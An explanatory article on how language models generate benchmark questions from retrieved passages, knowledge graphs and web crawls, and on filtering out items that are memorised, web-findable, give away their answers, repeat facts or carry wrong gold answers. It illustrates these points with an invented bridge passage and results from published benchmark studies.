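# Generating benchmark questions from retrieved facts, and checking that they are not too easy or answerable from the web

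## What generated benchmark questions are, and the ways they can be too easy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Writing good questions by hand is slow and expensive, and the questions soon become too easy for newer models, so developers increasingly have a language model write them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 31.2% used data that a language model had generated.

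An item is one question together with its gold answer, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The generator is the language model that writes the items. It works from a source text, which is a document, passage or database record that a program has fetched from a larger collection. This fetching is called retrieval.

### From a passage to a question

The common procedure is to "generate then filter", in the phrase that Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) use in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana*. Take an invented passage about an imaginary bridge:

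> The Corvane Bridge opened in 1931. Engineers closed it in 1958, after a survey found that the northern pier had sunk 11 centimetres. A ferry carried traffic until the bridge reopened in 1961.

The designer gives the generator this passage and asks for a question that makes sense to someone who hasn't read it. The generator returns the question "How far had the northern pier of the Corvane Bridge sunk when engineers closed the bridge in 1958?" with the gold answer "11 centimetres".

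The designer then filters the draft questions. One check is whether the passage supports the answer and whether the question makes sense without the passage. A draft reading "How far had it sunk, according to the survey?" would fail. In another check, a filter model attempts the question without the passage, and the designer removes the draft if the model solves it, in this case by answering "11 centimetres".

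DataMorgana, a tool from Filice and colleagues, generates three candidate items per document, discards those that refer back to the document or contradict it, and keeps one of the rest. *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) used it to produce 895 items for a competition between systems that look up documents before answering. *DR Pixel* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 500-question benchmark on scientific papers. Its four automatic checks test whether a question is plausible, whether the evidence for its answer is sufficient, whether answering the visual questions really requires a figure, table or equation, and whether a model could answer from memory alone. Human experts then review and reword the remaining questions.

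### Why a model can write questions it could not answer

A model can set an exam for models as strong as itself, or stronger, because it sees the source text and the tested model does not. Given a document *d*, the generator produces a question *q* and an answer *a* together. The tested model has to produce *a* from *q* alone. No model could answer how far the Corvane pier sank without having seen the fact somewhere, but almost any model can turn the passage into a question about it. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

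In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) call the source text "privileged information". They argue that without it, the generator's own ability limits how hard its questions can be, and the generator may invent wrong answers. They point out that ChatGPT scored above 97% on an earlier benchmark whose generator wrote questions from memory, but only about 60% on theirs. This gap fits their argument, though part of it arises because AutoBencher also searches for topics on which models do badly.

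The advantage is easy to lose, because the tested model may have read the same passage in training or be able to find it with a search tool, or the question may include enough of the passage to reveal the answer.

### Five faults

Suppose the passage had described the Golden Gate Bridge, and the generator had asked when it opened. Most models would remember the answer, 1937, because so many web pages mention it. Designers usually catch such questions with a closed-book test, in which a model answers without documents or search. They do not always discard them. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, tags the questions that a model solves without the source fact and keeps them as a separate subset for analysis.

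A question about an obscure fact is still too easy if its wording or answer options give the answer away. For example, if a question asks why engineers closed the Corvane Bridge in 1958 and offers a boat race, a film shoot, a royal visit and a sunken pier, a reader can pick the sunken pier without having heard of the bridge. Models can also answer correctly from the options alone when the item is not flawed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that they sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then answer it, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, therefore flags success from the options alone only if models also fail to reconstruct the question.

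Questions without answer options can also give clues to their answers. Majurski and Matuszek saw a loose trend of models doing better on longer generated questions. They suspect the extra detail gives a model more to match against its training text.

If a local history site carries the passage, and anyone who pastes the original question into a search engine finds "11 centimetres" in the first result, the question is web-findable. This means that a search within a stated limit, such as one query or ten, finds the answer.

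The problem is worse if a quiz site has published the question and answer together. A model trained on that page may have memorised the pair without learning anything about bridges. A search agent, a model that searches and reads over several steps before answering, can just copy the answer, so its reasoning collapses into a lookup, as *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts it. Balepur and colleagues test for this by searching the web for the question and gold answer together, and they flag an item only if a page contains it exactly or almost exactly. By this test, 47% of TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark about common misconceptions, appears online, although the search tool misses a fair number of items that human searchers find. Such pages may predate a benchmark or appear only after its release.

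The last fault is repetition across the set. A second item asking "What drop in its northern pier led to the closure of the Corvane Bridge?" tests the same fact again, and a hundred items asking when a hundred bridges opened come close to testing one narrow skill a hundred times. Repetition gives one success too much weight and makes the benchmark look larger than it is, though it makes no single item easier. People also write repetitive questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities among the 4,326 human-written questions of OpenAI's SimpleQA. Generators are prone to repetition because, as Filice and colleagues note, language models tend to ask the obvious question about every document.

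A web-derived item, one that takes its fact from a public web page, is not necessarily too easy. Checkable facts need a source, and a fact on a public page can still be hard to find. "Which bridge did a ferry replace for three years after a survey of its piers?" draws on the same passage as the original question but leaves out the one name that would lead a search engine straight to it. Balepur and colleagues likewise do not flag an item when the web contains only the knowledge behind it.

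### Too easy for what purpose?

Wording that gives away the answer, answers that are already published, and accidental repeats spoil any benchmark. Questions that a model can answer from memory or by searching are a flaw only in some benchmarks, because others may be designed to measure recall or search skill.

| What the benchmark tests | The model remembers the fact | One search finds the answer |
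|---|---|---|
| Recall | The ability under test | Harmless, as long as models have no search tool |
| Search skill | A fault | A fault |
| Reasoning | A fault if the model remembers the conclusion itself | A fault if models can search and a page states the conclusion |
| Dangerous knowledge beyond what the web offers | Part of what the test is looking for | A fault |

A test of recall may even require that its answers be on the web. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports. The researchers reason that every large model has probably trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall the fact, not that it never saw it. Such a question is still too easy if every model can answer it, so they kept questions that were hard for a group of open-source models. The suite tests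 search separately, which is useful because a model's scores on the two can differ widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall and 73.2% on search.

A question meant to test search skill is too easy if a model can answer it from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a widely used test of web browsing, with all its tools switched off and four attempts per question. A high score on BrowseComp may therefore partly reflect what a model knew before it searched. The paper's own benchmark uses human-written questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old, and no model tested got above 2% without tools. It also excludes questions whose answer appears in the first three pages of search results for the question text.

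A search question can also be too hard, since one that no search can answer tests nothing. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) requires a search for the whole question to fail, but each step to be recoverable with a targeted query that does not contain the answer.

It is harder to tell whether a question tests reasoning. "How old was the Corvane Bridge when engineers closed it?" needs two dates and a subtraction. A model can skip the subtraction if it has read that "the 27-year-old bridge" closed in 1958. If it has never seen the dates, it will fail however well it subtracts, so its failure isn't evidence about its reasoning. For such questions, Bean and colleagues advise testing the background knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. Designers can also give the model the passage along with the question, which makes memory and search largely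 irrelevant.

Tests for dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, are meant to measure what a model adds to the resources people already have. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that models should be compared with the most accessible alternative, the internet. A model that repeats what one search would have found adds little. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, give more weight to a test whose questions are meant to be impossible to find online than to tests that draw on published information or resemble a textbook quiz. They also prefer that test because it focuses on practical know-how. Even so, they consider low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous, because real tasks involve much that a question cannot capture.

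### Difficulty is not validity

Li and colleagues define a benchmark's difficulty as the best model's error rate on it (one minus the highest accuracy), so difficulty depends on which models are tested. An item is valid if it is clear, has one correct answer and has the right gold answer, regardless of how models score on it. Difficulty and validity are easy to confuse because an invalid item looks hard. If the generator had misread the Corvane passage and recorded "12 centimetres" as the gold answer, every model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong, and the item would pass a difficulty filter.

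A question that models fail to answer may be flawed rather than hard. *ARCH-B*, a 2026 benchmark of architectural understanding, started with 2,200 generated questions and tested four models on them. No model solved 147 of the questions, and *ARCH-B* treated these as potentially difficult, ambiguous or invalid, to be sorted by hand. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes the choice of filter model as a way to set the benchmark's difficulty that doesn't affect whether the answers are correct. Human reviewers judged 76% of its questions valid.

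Cleaning a benchmark can make it easier. Haas and colleagues made theirs more accurate by removing ambiguous questions, resolving conflicts between sources and allowing sensible ranges for numerical answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4. They then made the benchmark harder by dropping questions that all the leading models got right, and the score fell to 55.6.

### What an easy benchmark hides

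Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and every model answers the same 450 correctly, so only the other 50 can distinguish the models. If one model solves 30 of those and another solves 40, they differ by 20 percentage points on those items but by only 2 points overall, at 96% and 98%. The overall gap is just inside the 95% margin of error, which is about 2.1 points by the usual formula for sampling error.

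Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. They do not regard saturation as bad in itself, because scores near the ceiling on a valid benchmark of a well-defined skill may mean that models have mastered it. Saturation is a problem when the scores are high because the questions were easy.

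When questions are too easy, a benchmark overstates ability and may also rank models in the wrong order. Majurski and Matuszek had several language models write questions from the same passages, then compared the resulting rankings with those from human-written questions. With questions written by Llama 4 Maverick, the rank correlation was 0.954, where 1 means an identical order. GPT-4.1-mini wrote long, detailed questions that were too easy for the models tested, and the correlation fell to 0.607.

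## Choosing the sources and the facts to ask about

The choice of facts determines much of a benchmark's difficulty. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) used one procedure to turn facts from 14 subject areas into multiple-choice questions, then tested 18 openly available models on them. Every model scored at least 19 percentage points higher in its best area than in its worst, and for one the gap was 36 points. Psychology and behaviour was the easiest area for 17 of the models, and media and communication was the hardest for 14. These differences may come from the models' training data, or from wrong options that were easier to rule out in some areas.

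### Six kinds of source

A designer needs to know how likely models are to have trained on a source, how easily a search finds its facts, how often those facts are wrong and how fast they change. The table gives rough tendencies for each of these. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities.

| Source | In training data? | Ease of search | Reliability | Rate of change |
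|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | Very likely | Easy | Good, with citations to check | Slow for settled subjects |
| General web crawl | Likely | Varies by page | Mixed | None in a saved copy, though live pages move on |
| Knowledge graph | Likely, if articles state the same facts | Easy for a named entity | Worse for obscure entities | Depends on the property |
| Scientific papers | More likely on well-studied topics | Easy if the question keeps distinctive terms | Varies, and later work may disagree | Slow after publication |
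| Private documents | Unlikely while they stay private | Public search can't reach them | Outsiders can't check | Depends on the organisation |
| Newly published records | Unlikely, if the fact itself is new | Often easy | Little time for corrections | Often fast at first |

Wikipedia is a convenient source because it covers many subjects and cites its evidence. Developers train models on it for similar reasons, sometimes after turning it into questions and answers. In *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) had models write about 14 million question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia, then expanded the set to 71 million. Training on a selection of these raised a small model's SimpleQA score from 3.5% to 8.0%, even though the researchers had removed training questions that overlapped with the tests. A designer who generates questions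 from Wikipedia may therefore duplicate questions that some models have already trained on.

With a knowledge graph, the designer doesn't have to extract facts from prose and can easily sample them by country, date or type. But errors in the graph carry over into the gold answers. In *DRBENCHER*, stale or wrong database entries caused 35% of the errors that human reviewers found, mostly in company filings, where figures change every quarter.

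For scientific papers, the size of the surrounding literature matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of them against public catalogues. They modelled the accuracy of the references as

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Both *P* and *S* raised accuracy, and together they explained 60% of its variation across 16 models. This suggests drawing on papers from small fields, although remembering that a paper exists is different from remembering what it found.

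Models can't answer questions about private documents from memory or a public search, but readers of the results can't verify the gold answers. Storing each answer with the means of checking it partly solves this problem. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks, stores each answer with a database query that reproduces it, an exact passage, or a set of links in a graph, so its designers could recheck the whole set automatically. An organisation could run the same check internally without releasing its files.

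Newly published records look safest, provided their content hasn't appeared earlier. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses only biomedical papers that became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tests. It dates each paper by its first appearance, whether on a preprint server, online or in print, which ruled out 95 candidates with earlier preprints.

A new page may report an old fact. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined four fact-checked claims from late 2025 for which models with earlier training cutoffs could still write articles suspiciously close to the published ones, partly because some claims concerned events or policies from before the cutoffs. LiveBrowseComp's 90-day limit avoids this problem because it applies to the facts themselves. A recent date also doesn't make a source representative. *SHELF* (2026) points out that new documents prevent direct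 overlap with training data but keep whatever bias their source has.

### LiveRAG: filtering a web crawl

LiveRAG takes its source texts from FineWeb-10BT, a fixed sample of public web pages. Web crawls like this one contain advertisements, diaries and job postings as well as useful articles, so Carmel and colleagues built their pool of documents in four steps.

1. A language model lists broad topics that would suit a question-answering system, then lists subtopics under each.
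2. A program uses the subtopics as search queries on the crawl and collects the documents that match.
3. The program removes duplicates and documents that are too short or too long.
4. A language model scores each remaining document from 1 to 5 for factuality, interest, credibility, toxic language, sexual content and outdated content. The program drops documents that miss the preset thresholds.

DataMorgana, the question-writing tool, then picks a document at random from the pool. For questions that need two documents, a model drafts three questions that the first document answers only in part, each with a search query for the missing information. The program fetches five documents per query, and the model chooses the document that best complements the first.

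The scoring instructions define factuality as containing facts about something "expected to be found on Wikipedia" or in a similar encyclopedia. This favours clear, checkable facts, but it also favours the material that models know best, which reduces the benefit of searching a wider crawl. Letting a model propose the topics probably has the same effect. The credibility score has a different weakness. A model that reads a single page in isolation can recognise an advertisement more easily than a plausible false claim. Carmel and colleagues acknowledge that other documents in the crawl may contradict a gold answer, and they removed problematic items by hand.

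The finished questions still varied widely in difficulty. The researchers estimated this from the competitors' scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and it models the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it. The middle half of the questions had difficulties between −2.143 and 0.236, on a scale from −6 to 6. Higher values mean harder questions under this formula, and difficulty had a correlation of −0.97 with the average score. The paper's own labels for the four quarters run the other way, with the lowest values called the most difficult, which conflicts with both the formula and the correlation.

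The 137 questions built from two documents were clearly harder than the 758 built from one, with an average difficulty of 0.091 against −1.083. GPT-4.1, answering from memory without any documents, beat some of the competing systems, but the best teams outscored it by combining retrieval with Falcon3-10B, a small open model. Every competitor had to use Falcon3, so the difficulty estimates may partly reflect that model's weaknesses.

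### Starting from facts instead of documents

PROOF begins with a copy of Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia, with a cutoff of 20 July 2026. A dated copy lets anyone check a gold answer against the data it came from, even if editors later change the live entry.

Many facts in a knowledge graph, such as a bridge's number in a library catalogue, would make dull questions. One expert therefore reviewed 14,932 pairs of an entity type and a property, and marked 3,213 as relevant. A program sampled entities, kept only their relevant facts, and turned these into questions, adding a date or period where the fact needed one. It also gave each fact an identifier, so that two wordings of the same fact would not be counted twice.

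A language model then reviewed the resulting 20,266 questions. It removed 1,780 for faults such as malformed wording, ambiguous or wrong answers, and phrasing that gave the answer away. It reworded another 716 to read more smoothly and left the remaining 17,770 unchanged, for a total of 18,486. The models tested scored between 6.6% and 57.6%, compared with 8.6% for random guessing. The lowest scorer fell below chance because it usually chose "I don't know".

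The expert's labels let the designers directly control which facts they asked about, but no second person checked the relevance judgements. Three of the tested models belong to the same family as the reviewing model, which Chetvergov and colleagues warn may have introduced a stylistic bias. Nobody edited the questions by hand after the automatic review.

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from Wikipedia sentences that cite evidence. Suppose one says that engineers closed the Corvane Bridge in 1958 and that it reopened in 1961, with a citation for each date. The program splits the sentence into two claims. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "it" in the second with "the Corvane Bridge". The program then fetches the cited pages, and a model checks whether they support each claim. Only supported claims become questions.

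This check was necessary because a substantial share of claims lacked support in the text that the program retrieved. Usually the page had gone offline, had loaded incompletely or had its evidence in a video. From 2,000 recent articles, the method produced 1,838 questions for about $18 in model fees. Human reviewers accepted 189 of the 200 questions they sampled, and most of the ones they rejected were badly formed.

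The researchers recorded the date and language of the evidence, and difficulty varied with both. Without documents, GPT-5 answered 48.4% of questions with evidence from 2024 but only 30.4% of those with evidence from 2025. It answered 41.9% of questions with English evidence and 31.5% of those with evidence in another language. GPT-4.1, whose training data ends in 2024, still answered 24.1% of the questions with 2025 evidence. It may have guessed some of them, but others probably concern older facts that a newer page repeats.

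### Popular facts and obscure facts

Facts about popular entities are usually easy to verify because many people write about them and correct each other's mistakes. Models also train on that writing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the effect with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text preceding the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. They then asked about the fact directly, without that text.

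Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Its recall of these stored facts varied much more with popularity. When it answered without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. An obscure Wikipedia fact may therefore stop being hard once the tested model reasons before answering, so a designer who screens questions using answers given without reasoning will overestimate their difficulty.

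An entity's popularity also affects recall more for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.242 for the least popular group to 0.387 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed below 0.09 in every group. A weak model fails on nearly everything, so it is a poor guide to which facts are obscure.

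Choosing obscure entities also causes problems. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had models write about rivers, natural disasters and car models. Depending on the category, the sources supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about popular entities and 50% to 63% of its claims about rare ones. But many rare entities had Wikipedia pages of only one or two sentences, too little to check an answer against. Rare entities also tend to share names; English Wikipedia, for example, has eight Colorado Rivers. The researchers excluded very short pages, which made their set slightly more popular than intended. They also found that Wikidata gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156.

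Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, had similar trouble building a test of facts at seven levels of obscurity. About 12% of his obscure Wikidata questions used a name that could refer to more than one thing. When he tried a wider variety of obscure facts, between 33% and 46% of the candidates failed a check against the web. Asking a model to write harder questions from memory didn't work either, because about 82% of its questions were in the two easiest levels regardless of the instructions.

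Obscure facts can also be trivial, like the founding dates of Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA. AutoBencher guards against this with a salience rule, which restricts questions to subjects important enough to test.

The newest evidence weakens the case for choosing obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, published in August 2026, tested 32 models without search on 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned facts. The three strongest recalled at least one verified answer for more than 97% of the questions. Many of these facts have several documented accounts, which gives a model more than one way to be right, so the result may overstate how well models recall obscure facts in general. A generated benchmark whose single gold answer comes from one account will also mark a model wrong for giving another legitimate account.

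A model may also fail a search question about a rare entity because its search tool missed the page, even if its queries were sensible. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that retrieval systems that match texts by meaning have systematic trouble with rare entities.

A better compromise may be to ask for a rarely repeated fact about a well-documented entity. Li found that, for entities with pages in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models answered questions about names correctly 73% of the time but questions about years only 47% of the time. Li explains that thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few give its opening year. The two rates were almost equal for obscure entities. The size of the gap for prominent entities is uncertain because that group had only 39 questions. Asking about well-documented entities also avoids much of the trouble with thin pages and shared names.

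### What to record

A benchmark builder should record the source's name and version, such as "Wikidata, 20 July 2026", because Wikidata changes constantly. If the benchmark relies on new facts, the builder should also record the date each fact first appeared publicly.

The selection rule should include the search queries, the scoring instructions and thresholds, any expert labels, and the number of candidates that each step removed. The exact instructions matter because a reader who saw only the word "factuality", for example, would not know that LiveRAG's definition of it favoured encyclopedia-like pages.

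A popularity threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the measure, language and period used. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. *KARLA* (2026) uses a set of entities with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week, a limit that is stricter for some subjects than for others. Based on Braslavski and colleagues' totals for 2024, the average English Wikipedia page had about 29 views a week for a river and about 910 for a car model. A limit of 100 would admit some rivers of above-average popularity but exclude the average car model, so a benchmark that covers several subjects should set a separate threshold for each.

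## Writing questions and answers from retrieved text

Once a designer has chosen the sources, a language model has to turn them into questions. AutoBencher, the 2024 system by Li and colleagues, searches through many topics, writes a short test on each, and keeps the topic whose test best meets a set of numerical goals.

### How AutoBencher searches for hard topics

The designer names a broad domain, such as history. The program then repeats these steps eight times:

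1. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, proposes five narrow topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution.
2. The program applies its salience rule to drop unimportant topics. In factual domains, a topic passes if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 page views.
3. For each remaining topic, the program searches Wikipedia and gives the generator the most relevant articles. The generator writes 50 questions that make sense without the articles, with answers that the articles support.
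4. A candidate model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mistral-7B, answers the questions without seeing the articles.
5. The program adds each topic and the candidate's accuracy to a running list, which the generator reads before it proposes the next five topics.

If the list shows 93% for key figures of the Industrial Revolution and 70% for the history of science, the generator can propose more topics similar to the history of science. After the last round, the program uses the scores of 17 models to choose a topic, then generates a larger set of 300 to 500 questions on it.

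Let *v* be the list of the models' accuracies on one topic's test. The program calculates:

- difficulty = 1 − max(*v*)
- separation = mean(|*v* − mean(*v*)|)
- novelty = 1 − rank correlation(*v̂*, *v*)
- salience = 1 if the topic passes the salience rule, and 0 otherwise

Here *v̂* is a prediction of *v*, which the program makes by linear regression from the same models' scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is high when the new test ranks the models in an order that the older benchmarks don't predict. Among the salient topics, the program picks the one with the highest value of

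novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation

with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, which gives the three terms a similar scale. For example, suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40%. The difficulty is 0.4 and the separation is about 0.067. If the rank correlation is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.67, or 1.57.

This formula does not measure whether the gold answers are correct. A wrong gold answer raises the difficulty, and random noise in the scores can raise the novelty. Li and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to check the answers separately, and found errors in about 5% of them, from 3% in mathematics to about 7% in history and science.

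The table shows the difficulty Li and colleagues report for AutoBencher's questions and for existing human-written ones. The middle column is for a version of AutoBencher that proposes topics without seeing earlier accuracies.

| Domain | Human-written | AutoBencher without feedback | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 |
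| Mathematics | 0.386 | not reported | 0.514 |
| Multilingual | 0.606 | not reported | 0.113 |

Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in every domain, but the multilingual figures contradict this, and separation in mathematics fell from 0.178 to 0.122. The human-written questions in history, economics and science come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which models can gain marks by guessing, so part of the gap may be due to the format.

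The rankings changed too. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on the existing economics tests but 16th on a test about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of which topics are hard for current models.

The generator needed the articles to write difficult questions. When it wrote economics questions without them, the difficulty was 0.0 because Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo answered every question correctly. The median model scored 95%. This result is better evidence for the value of source texts than the comparison with ChatGPT's scores on an earlier benchmark, because the same system wrote the questions with and without the articles.

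The difficulty of AutoBencher's questions seems to come largely from their topics rather than their wording. Questions that people wrote on the same topics were also novel and difficult. Some of AutoBencher's published samples are weak. One asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from a set of only odd numbers, then an even number from a set of only even numbers. Another asks what major advantage Fordism brought to industry, and the gold answer is that factories needed less manpower. "Lower prices" would also be a reasonable answer, but a grader might mark it wrong.

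### How a passage leads to easy questions

The simplest way for a generator to follow its instructions is to pick an obvious statement from the passage and rearrange it into a question. In *KNIGHT*, Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write multiple-choice questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored between 98% and 100% on them in all three subjects, at both difficulty levels. An automatic quality check removed many repeated and ambiguous questions, but the scores stayed just as high. Wrong options that were easy to rule out probably contributed to the high scores, along with easy wording.

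The passage about the Corvane Bridge, which closed in 1958 because of a sinking pier and reopened in 1961, shows four ways this happens.

| Problem | Easy draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | How far had the northern pier of the Corvane Bridge sunk? (11 centimetres) | By how much had one of the Corvane Bridge's supports subsided when it shut? (11 centimetres) |
| The most prominent fact | When did the Corvane Bridge open? (1931) | When did traffic return to the Corvane Bridge after its closure? (1961) |
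| An answer in one sentence | When did engineers close the Corvane Bridge? (1958) | About how many years did the closure of the Corvane Bridge last? (3) |
| A clue that names the answer | What vessel ferried traffic across while the Corvane Bridge was shut? (a ferry) | How did traffic cross at Corvane while the bridge was shut? (by ferry) |

Copying the page's wording into a question helps a search engine match the question to the page, and may prompt a model trained on the page to continue the sentence. The bridge's opening year is the fact most likely to appear on other pages about it. When one sentence contains the answer, a model only has to find it, but to work out how long the bridge was closed, the model needs two dates from different sentences.

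The revisions have problems too. If the southern pier had also sunk, "one of the supports" would be ambiguous. The last revision no longer contains the word "ferried", but most people would still guess a ferry. Even after rewording, a question needs to be tested to see whether models can guess the answer.

### Specifying the type of question and user

DataMorgana, the tool that produced the LiveRAG questions, gives the generator different instructions each time to make the questions more varied. Filice and colleagues found that without such instructions, a generator tends to write long, detailed questions full of technical terms and often opens them in the same way. They generated 2,019 questions from papers about coronaviruses and compared the grammatical pattern of each question's first five words. A fixed prompt produced 573 patterns, and the three most common covered 16% of the questions.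 DataMorgana produced 1,248 patterns, and the top three covered 6%.

The designer configures the tool in plain language. Each setting has several options that exclude one another, with a probability for each. The default settings for questions are:

- whether the question seeks a short fact or an open-ended explanation
- whether it begins with some information about the user
- whether it is a short or long natural question, or a short or long search query
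- whether its terms are close to the document's or far from them

These settings give 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Another setting describes the user, for example as an expert or a novice. For each question, the program draws a document and one option from each setting, then adds the options' descriptions to the prompt. Depending on the draw, the question might be "My grandfather used to drive over the Corvane Bridge. How far had its support subsided when they shut it?" or "corvane bridge subsidence amount".

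The question settings reduce repeated wording much more than the user settings do. Filice and colleagues counted how many questions shared a four-word sequence with another question, and found 92% with the fixed prompt and 37% with DataMorgana. Removing the user types from DataMorgana raised its figure only to 40%, while removing the question types raised it to 91%.

Wording a question differently from its source document can make it less precise. In the tool's example, the document gives the Amazon's average discharge in cubic metres per second. A question close to the document's wording asks for the river's average discharge, while the distant version asks how much water runs through the Amazon. Someone could reasonably answer the distant version with the annual volume, which would not match the gold answer.

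Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, measured a related drawback of DataMorgana. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each question could be answered from its source document. The fixed prompt scored 0.96 on Wikipedia articles and 0.98 on the coronavirus papers, while DataMorgana scored 0.86 and 0.89. They suggest that the fixed prompt does better because it lets the generator choose a type of question that suits the document. An instruction to write an open-ended question is hard to follow if the document is a list of dates.

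These experiments measured quality and variety, not difficulty. A varied set could still be easy, so a designer can't infer from these results that distant wording makes questions harder for current models.

### Summaries, answers and chains

A designer can also hide the original wording from the generator. Suppose the program first condenses the Corvane passage to "Road bridge, shut for three years because of subsidence, with boats in the meantime". A question written from this note can't copy the passage's phrases. But the note omits the 11 centimetres, and nothing in it shows that other bridges also fit the question "Which bridge shut for three years because of subsidence?" The designer needs to check the finished item against the original passage, because any mistake in the note will carry over into the gold answer.

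Another method is to choose the answer first, such as the Corvane Bridge, and have the generator describe it without naming it. The answer is short and easy to grade, and the question leaves out the most useful search term. Li and colleagues point out that noticing information while browsing is easier than looking for a particular piece of it, and this method takes advantage of that difference. However, the designer has to check that no other bridge fits the description, which is much harder than confirming that the Corvane Bridge does.

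KNIGHT combines summaries with chains of facts from a knowledge graph, which it builds for each topic from Wikipedia:

1. The program retrieves up to five passages about the topic, and GPT-4o-mini writes a structured summary of it.
2. The program keeps the summary only if it overlaps enough with at least one passage.
3. The model extracts facts from the summary as links, such as "Corvane Bridge, designed by, Ines Marlow".
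4. The program checks the links against Wikidata's types and for consistency with the summaries, then repeats the process for each new entity up to a set depth.
5. To write a question, it follows a path through the graph and gives the model the summaries and links along that path. The model returns a question, the answer and three wrong options.
6. A validator, also GPT-4o-mini, rejects questions that are ungrammatical, ambiguous, off topic or unsupported, or whose options overlap.

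A hop is one link in a chain of facts. If one link is that Marlow designed the Corvane Bridge and another is that Marlow taught at Tarn College, a two-hop question might be "At which college did the designer of the Corvane Bridge teach?" The overlap check in step 2 is weak because a summary can share most of its words with a passage and still contain a wrong number.

The small Llama model scored between 84% and 87% on KNIGHT's Level 1 questions, which use short paths, and between 66% and 79% on Level 3, which uses longer ones. These questions are clearly harder than those written from passages alone, partly because the graph supplies related entities for the wrong options. The lower scores therefore aren't evidence that models had to reason through every link.

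Amanlou and colleagues measured how strongly the wrong options competed with the right one by the entropy of the model's choice,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to option *i*. With four options and natural logarithms, *H* ranges from 0 for complete certainty to about 1.39 for an even split. The highest average for KNIGHT was 0.083. Even there, the model was nearly certain of most of its choices, including many of the wrong ones. Incorrect gold answers would produce the same pattern, but people scored 89% to 92% on Level 3, which suggests that most of the answers are right.

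The questions were still fairly easy for GPT-4o, a stronger model, which scored 93% to 96% on Level 1 and 86% to 87% on Level 3. People's scores fell by a similar amount between the levels.

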